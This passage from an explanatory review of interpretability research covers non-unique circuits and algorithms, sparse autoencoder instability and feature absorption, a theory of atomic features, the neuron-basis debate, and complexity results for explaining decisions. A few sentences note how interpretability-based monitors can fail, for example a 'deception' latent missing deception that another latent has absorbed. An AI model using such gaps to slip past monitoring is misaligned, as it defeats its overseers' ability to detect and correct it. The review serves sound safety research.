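- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding.

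The proof builds a map whose coordinates each identify the whole input. This is possible because a single real number can encode which of the countably many inputs the network received. The algorithm's variables can then be read from any coordinate. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused point in activation space. The proof uses a point from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network passes the interchange test because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

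A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained invertible neural networks to serve as maps. They worked mainly with small networks on the pair-matching task, then with language models that had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Alice, Bob and the snack. The proposed algorithm for these sentences had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. They aligned it with models of 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size, which had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they violate its fifth assumption. In the largest model, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task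 after about 3,000 training steps.

In a further experiment, the map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train it. The map had apparently learned about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for any name.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same experiment, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly as the model did. But an investigator who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, which is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. Similarly, an investigator who requires each variable to occupy its own neurons assumes that neurons are the right units. An interchange intervention therefore can't determine what features are, because the investigator has to assume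 something about them before running it.

In the pair-matching task, for example, Sutter and colleagues used linear maps and found the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, they found them in every layer. The third layer may store the variables in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map may have computed them itself. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards the linear hypothesis but could not formally justify this preference. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but this only weakly supports linear maps because most of the work they survey assumed linearity from the start.

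Requiring a linear map does not guarantee a unique explanation either. The XOR networks had many explanations even under the stricter rule that each variable must occupy its own neurons.

### Prediction and control without uniqueness

One pragmatic reply is that an explanation is useful if engineers can use it to predict what a system will do and to change it, even if another explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided researchers say which goals an explanation should serve.

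Geiger and colleagues develop the reply in response to the theorem. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough rules, nearly any physical object implements any computation. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm relative to a very permissive class of maps, since an investigator can use even a contrived map to predict the effect of each intervention. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. A good explanation of a network should support similar predictions about untried inputs. A map that matches how the network stores information might support them, but one made for the tested inputs doesn't.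 Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables inside language models, and the results helped predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task.

The pragmatic standard is a good answer to the theorem, and it provides a test, which the alignment maps that failed on new names also fail. The standard is less helpful when several explanations pass every available test. This hardly matters for XOR, because the network has only four possible inputs and all the explanations predict its output on each. For a language model, two explanations can lead to the same predictions on every prompt in a test set but different predictions on a prompt no one has thought of, such as a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on practical success should therefore state the conditions under which they expect it to continue.

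### When different explanations are compatible

Another reply is that many explanations can be true at once. A description of an algorithm doesn't conflict with a description of the components that run it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components running it changed. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this objection. They held the behaviour and the level of description fixed, and counted explanations as conflicting only if they involved different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

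Even then, conflicting explanations can agree on part of what a network does. In the second XOR network, all 12 locations that passed the interchange test have the same neuron computing "both" or its negation. Consistency alone also allowed this neuron's activations to be read as "neither", so the interchange test narrowed the choice. An investigator can state what the neuron does without choosing among the 12. The same approach would suit a safety claim. A developer can rely on the claim that a model checks a certain variable before refusing a request if every explanation that passes the tests includes that check. If some explanations leave the variable out, the developer needs an experiment that distinguishes them.

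In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real language models. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. Their search method removed connections between attention heads and MLPs whenever doing so barely changed the output. They ran the search three times for each of five sets of words in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

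Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the search. In the largest model, two circuits for words from different frequency ranges shared on average 37% of their combined connections, while circuits from two runs on words from the same range shared only 39%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found only for one frequency range. The average gain on the other word sets was between 81% and 97% of the gain on that range's own set, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly with their own range. Connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Interchange interventions also showed that representations from one range could replace those from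 another. The same procedure found two distinct mechanisms in six small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two distinct rules, which shows that it could detect a real difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

This supports the idea that structurally different circuits can share a mechanism, at least when the parts are whole attention heads and MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for specialization at particular word positions or among features inside a component. Their study also implies that any single circuit is less informative, and they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

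They also found a problem with how researchers measure faithfulness. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### From small networks to large ones

The XOR results show by counterexample that zero circuit error does not guarantee a unique circuit, and that perfect interchange-intervention accuracy does not guarantee a unique algorithm or a unique location for it. A researcher who reports only these scores for a large model has therefore not shown that the explanation is unique.

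We can't infer from these results how many explanations a large model has. The number grew with network size, which suggests that a large model has very many. But a wrong explanation is more likely to fail a test in a language model, which can be given an endless supply of prompts, than in an XOR network, whose four inputs allow only 16 base–source combinations. Large models also learn many tasks at once, and training the small networks on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Researchers can't count the explanations directly, because an exhaustive search of a large model would take far too much computation.

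Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The small final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. Together with the Pythia experiments, this makes it unlikely that circuits become unique in larger models. Researchers have much less evidence about whether the algorithms they propose for large models are unique, because they usually test only a few candidates.

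## Tests of whether trained networks have natural units

Researchers could manage without a definition of a feature if their measurements kept finding the same units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a set of units must be unique and complete, and that its members must not break down into smaller units. Many researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find such a set. They could test this by training several SAEs and comparing their dictionaries.

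### Changing the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a network has one natural set of units, two seeds should lead to the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the sixth MLP of the small model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed.

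Dictionaries list their latents in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that made average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the matching once with encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once with decoder directions, which latents add to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and 30% did in dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in the larger model Llama 3 8B.

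Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the SAE trained with the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted where the latent would be active, compared with an average of 0.72.

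Agreement across seeds depends a good deal on the SAE's design. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, while using larger dictionaries or allowing more latents to be active at once reduced it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many models, layers and SAE designs, stable latents carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. An unstable latent, which has no match across seeds, usually has little effect by itself and responds to some rare surface pattern in the text. But unstable latents also reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different sets of directions. In that case the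 plane is a better candidate for a natural unit than any of the latents, which fits the argument of Engels and colleagues that some features have more than one dimension.

The small average effect of unstable latents is only partly reassuring for safety work. A latent that matters once in a million tokens will barely change that average, and dangerous behaviour may well be that rare.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

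When researchers train a larger dictionary, one latent often splits into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Splitting like this need not be a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and a researcher can combine them. But how specific an SAE's latents are depends partly on the dictionary's size, which the researcher chooses.

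Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only divide the same information more finely or also contain information that smaller ones lack. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If an added latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it supplies new information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This rule predicted the effect on reconstruction fairly well.

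Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no similar latent in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 on inputs without this phrase to 3.29 on inputs with it, twice the increase in the larger SAE's error. Small SAEs therefore miss some information altogether.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see how common such compounds were, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns to rebuild another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary.

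The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

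This is good evidence that many latents are not independent atoms, but weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. The network may also give related concepts similar directions without computing one from the others.

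### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome effect when one property implies another, as "is the word *short*" implies "starts with S". Suppose the network has a direction for each property, and the two are at right angles. An SAE with one latent per property must activate both latents to reconstruct the activation for "short". It can lower its sparsity penalty by giving the "short" latent a direction that combines the two and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word, just as a single "red circle" latent had a lower penalty than separate latents for red and circle. The "short" latent has then absorbed part of the more general "starts with S" latent.

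They first produced the effect in a toy example with four artificial features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features' directions.

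The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. One latent in an SAE with 16,000 latents seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the token "short", even though a linear probe could detect that the token starts with S and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

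To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent. This affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The "short" latent therefore carried information about the letter S, even though its label didn't mention it.

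Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where a single latent has taken over and the main latent is completely inactive. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the linear probes.

An inactive latent does not show that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. A monitor that watches a "deception" latent could miss deception about one subject if a latent for that subject has absorbed it. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, and those passages would not reveal the gap.

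### Reconstruction error as lost computing power

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. To find out how much the error matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's output, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rises. They often report the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the replacement doesn't raise the loss and 0% means it raises the loss as much as setting the activations to zero. For the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, this figure rose from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304.

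These percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because they compare it with setting a whole layer's activations to zero, which leaves the model nearly useless. A better comparison is with a model trained with less compute. Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training compute increases, so researchers can convert a rise in loss into an equivalent reduction in compute.

Suppose a model's loss is 3, zeroing a layer raises it to 10, and an SAE recovers 98% of the difference. The loss is then 3.14, or 4.7% above normal. If training with a tenth of the computing power would have raised the loss by 10%, we would expect training with about a third to raise it by 4.7%. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE and estimated that it then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

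The last improvements in loss take the most compute, so even a small error looks large when expressed as lost compute. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary was missing nine tenths of GPT-4's knowledge. But those last improvements also separate a leading model from a much weaker one, and the average loss doesn't show which abilities the SAE failed to capture.

Reconstruction error can also mislead researchers who intervene on a model by editing latents. If they change one latent and put the SAE's whole output back into the model, the result mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original activations and adding only the difference that the edit makes to the SAE's output.

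Better reconstruction would not settle whether the latents are natural units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an improved SAE whose latents human judges found about as interpretable as those of the earlier design. The review also discusses dead latents, which are never active and can make up 90% of a very large dictionary if nothing is done to prevent them. OpenAI reduced the figure to 7% for GPT-4, but an active latent need not correspond to a natural unit of the model.

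### A theory of atomic features

The results so far suggest that SAEs find no fixed set of units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that such a set may still exist, and that disagreements among SAEs are to be expected when their dictionaries are too small to hold all of it.

Under a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions out of a total of M, each with a positive strength, and the directions overlap little enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. These directions and their strengths are called atomic. If the inputs also thoroughly cover the possible combinations of K atomic directions, the atomic dictionary is unique in a strong sense. Any dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly must sometimes use at least K active entries, and at least 2K if it has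 fewer than M directions.

To explain why, they imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until that person has to describe a tree that stands alone. They then need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been better.

The assumption about combinations is strong. Smith's coloured shapes violate it because no shape is both red and blue, and for these shapes a dictionary of nine compounds is sparser than the six directions the network uses. The theorem therefore rules out compounds only when their parts also occur in enough other combinations.

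No SAE is likely to be large enough for all the atoms, so the most important result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Under what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, a well-trained SAE with the right level of sparsity recovers the atoms most common in its training data, and a larger one recovers more of them. More exactly, such an SAE is certain to recover an atom if the share of inputs that contain it is at least some constant times T(m), where m is the size of the dictionary and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common.

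The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees. Another theorem extends the principle to properties that imply one another, such as "dog" and "pet".

Three predictions follow, and Peng and colleagues tested them with top-k SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million texts:

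| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents in a small dictionary have matches in every larger one | 4,096 latents compared with five larger dictionaries | 73% and 69% of directions matched in all five, for the two models tested |
| Dictionaries trained on different data share latents | 16,384 latents, five sets of training data | 26% to 59% of directions matched; for principal components, at most 15% |
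| Large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific latents | Labelled first letters, places and species | Both kinds were recovered best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. The table below shows how many words with three different beginnings activated the latent that best represented "starts with a":

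| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general "a" latent, and each contained part of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. A molecule can also look polysemantic. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for each.

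### Where the theory and the earlier results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from counting different things. Seventy-three per cent of 4,096 latents is about 3,000, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. Those 3,000 could be stable while most latents in that dictionary vary between runs, as Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. The theory predicts something like this, because rarer atoms are harder to recover. The 26% to 59% overlap between dictionaries trained on different data is similar to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose got from different seeds. They interpret that figure as a sign of instability, while Peng and colleagues interpret similar figures as support for shared atoms.

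The matching rules also differ, since Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder directions to match, whereas the main figures from Peng and colleagues use only the decoder. This matters because two latents can have similar decoder directions but be active on different inputs. The "a" latent in the 2,048-latent dictionary had nearly the same decoder direction as its counterpart in the largest dictionary, but it was not active on most of the words shown in the table. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents were active, and found that 60% and 66% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary.

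Researchers do disagree about absorption. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues expect it to disappear in dictionaries that are large enough and allow enough active latents. In their own experiment, the dip in the "a" latent vanished when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that excessive sparsity is the main cause. Chanin and colleagues had also found more absorption in sparser SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds agreed less when they allowed more active latents or used larger dictionaries. The changes proposed to remove absorption could therefore make the dictionary less reproducible, and nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model.

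The models also differ. Leask, Chanin and their colleagues studied the residual streams of language models, which contain a separate vector for each token. Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. That vector is the model's final output, so researchers can't check whether later layers use a given direction, as they did in the ablation test that exposed absorption in Gemma. Peng and colleagues found that similar dictionaries recur in these embeddings, but nobody has tested whether the same holds inside a language model. They name residual streams as the natural next step.

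In the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents from one embedding model had patterns of activity that matched latents from the other, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. This agreement is notable because the models come from different companies, but it covers only about 8% of each dictionary.

### The case for neurons

An SAE is a second network, so its instability might have little to do with the model under study. Neurons are part of the model itself, so every investigator starts with the same ones. Most researchers had given up on neurons as units of analysis because so many seemed polysemantic, but several studies in 2026 argued that this was a mistake. Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do.

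Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the boldest claim for natural units in October. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Studies of older models in 2023 had produced much less encouraging results. OpenAI's attempt to explain neurons automatically, a project Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

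Cammarata blames the earlier results on poor tools and on flaws in the networks. His main example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks deal with a shortage of neurons by superposition, neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead they covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car.

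This casts doubt on how closely the toy models of Elhage and colleagues resemble real networks. It doesn't contradict the toy models themselves, because their artificial features had nothing in common, so there was no broader category to learn.

Deciding what counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron in Cammarata's study first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job with natural offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether "dog" and "greyhound" are separate features.

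Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relied less on judging whether a neuron's inputs look alike. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

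They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. A language model given the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, though only against random text, which is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they replaced strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

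*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, shifted the focus from a neuron's inputs to its output. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The study interpreted these vectors and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs, but its output does one thing, which is to promote the name "John".

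Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles rather than cases. It also doesn't count neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions. A neuron with a clear output can still be a poor detector. For example, a monitor that treated the "John" neuron as a sign of password cracking would raise false alarms about Bible study.

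### Objections to the neuron results

Part of Goodfire's case is that a model needs few of its neurons at any one moment. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If cutting training compute to a tenth raises loss by 10%, as assumed earlier, even a 2.9% rise is equivalent to halving that compute.

The figure also depends on which neurons one counts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once the shared expert was included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for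 the same loss to 12%.

inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary models, without experts, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A clear description of each neuron would still leave an investigator with hundreds of thousands of active parts to fit together for one token.

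The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons receive only a narrow range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also have not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, but they plan to do so in a separate study.

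Neurons are also only one part of a transformer. The residual stream has no special coordinates and attention heads have no MLP-style neurons, so those parts would still lack natural units even if every MLP neuron had a single clear meaning.

A broader objection concerns the texts researchers use to examine neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron might have one function in ordinary text and another in a jailbreak, and researchers who examined it only on ordinary text would conclude that it had just one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes, which they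 could find because their texts included examples of it.

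## Theorems on explaining a single decision

Even if researchers agreed on a network's units, they would still have to work out what those units do, which might take too much computation. Theorists have studied this difficulty longest for the problem of finding which parts of an input account for the output, without examining the network's internal components. A bank might ask, for example, which details of a loan application led its model to reject it. Papers in this area call the entries of an input "features", but "input variables" is a safer name because it distinguishes them from the features inside a network.

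### Three questions about one output

The rule f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, where each variable is 0 or 1, outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 1).

A sufficient reason is a set of variables whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other variables take. The smallest one here is {x₃}, because the output is always 1 when x₃ is 1. The set {x₁, x₂} is also sufficient, but it is larger.

The minimum change is the smallest number of variable flips that changes the output. Here it is 2, because no single flip is enough, but setting x₁ and x₃ to 0 changes the output to 0.

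Counting completions means fixing some variables and counting the settings of the rest that give a positive output. With x₁ fixed at 1, three of the four settings of x₂ and x₃ give an output of 1, and the exception is x₂ = x₃ = 0.

Checking every input is easy with three binary variables, which give eight inputs, but infeasible with 100, which give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Some answers take much less computation to find. For example, testing every change to one or two of 100 variables takes only 5,050 steps.

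### Which models are hard to explain

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are for decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer neural networks. A decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about the input variables that never asks about the same variable twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The multilayer networks have ReLU neurons and a yes-or-no output.

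| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class coNP contains the problems for which a quick check can confirm a "no" answer, rather than a "yes" answer as in NP. A single completion that changes the output shows that a set is not a sufficient reason, but there may be no quick way to show that no such completion exists.

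Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, where checking one choice against one response is quick. Finding the smallest sufficient reason has this form because it involves deciding whether fixing some set of at most k variables keeps the output the same for every setting of the others. Even confirming a correct guess at the set is itself a hard problem.

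#P contains counting problems. They ask how many solutions a quick check would accept, such as how many groups of 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, since any count above zero answers that question. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and #P harder still.

A simplified version of one proof shows where the hardness comes from. Suppose a museum has k cameras and wants to place them at junctions so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Build a network with one input per junction, set to 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 otherwise. For each corridor, between junctions a and b, add a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b). It is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. Let the network output 1 if all the corridor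 neurons are 0.

With no cameras, the output is 0. Changing at most k inputs can turn it to 1 exactly when k cameras are enough for the museum. A fast method for finding the smallest change in any network would therefore quickly solve the museum's problem, and with it every problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues proved the general result by showing that ReLU neurons can reproduce any logic circuit.

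In a perceptron, each variable adds a fixed amount to the sum regardless of the others, whereas the usefulness of a camera depends on where the other cameras are. To find the minimum change, one can therefore flip the variables one at a time, starting with the one that moves the sum furthest towards the threshold, until the output changes.

The table only partly supports the common belief that decision trees are easy to interpret. A person can follow a tree's path to a decision, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for that decision is NP-complete. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces a logical language for asking such questions and also shows that some simple ones are intractable for decision trees.

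For a perceptron, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of positive completions to within any chosen percentage, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks. Random sampling is a partial substitute, since testing 10,000 random completions will usually give the share of positive ones to within a percentage point. But sampling can't distinguish a share of zero from one in a trillion, and a safety investigator may need to know whether a model ever does something.

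Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case results, and a trained network may be easier to explain than one built to encode a puzzle. Making networks shallower does not generally solve the problem, because the results already hold for networks with only a few layers.

### Simple models that become hard to explain

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every setting of the other variables, including unrealistic ones. Suppose a decision tree distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels that determines the classification of every real digit might still fail the definition, because the remaining pixels could show part of a cat. One remedy is to train a second model to detect realistic images and ignore any setting that produces an image it rejects.

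Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that explaining the tree then becomes at least as hard as explaining the detector. If the detector is a multilayer network, finding the minimum change goes from polynomial to NP-complete for both decision diagrams and perceptrons, and finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both. The reason is clearest for a classifier that accepts only the input under study. Any other input changes its output, so the difficulty of finding the minimum change comes entirely from finding the nearest other input that the detector accepts as realistic. Amir and colleagues suggest that cruder detectors might make explanations easier to compute.

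A combination of simple models can also be hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that all the kinds of explanation they studied are intractable for just two linear classifiers that vote together. Several kinds are still tractable for a small number of decision trees.

Neural additive models show how interactions between input variables can make a decision hard to explain. Such a model gives each variable its own small network and adds up the results, so the variables never interact. Investigators can find the smallest sufficient reasons for its decisions using a verifier, a program that proves whether a network's output can change within a given range of inputs. The number of calls to the verifier grows only in proportion to the number of variables. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and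 colleagues (2026) proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard if each small network can read several variables, even with a fixed limit on how many. The problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks in general.

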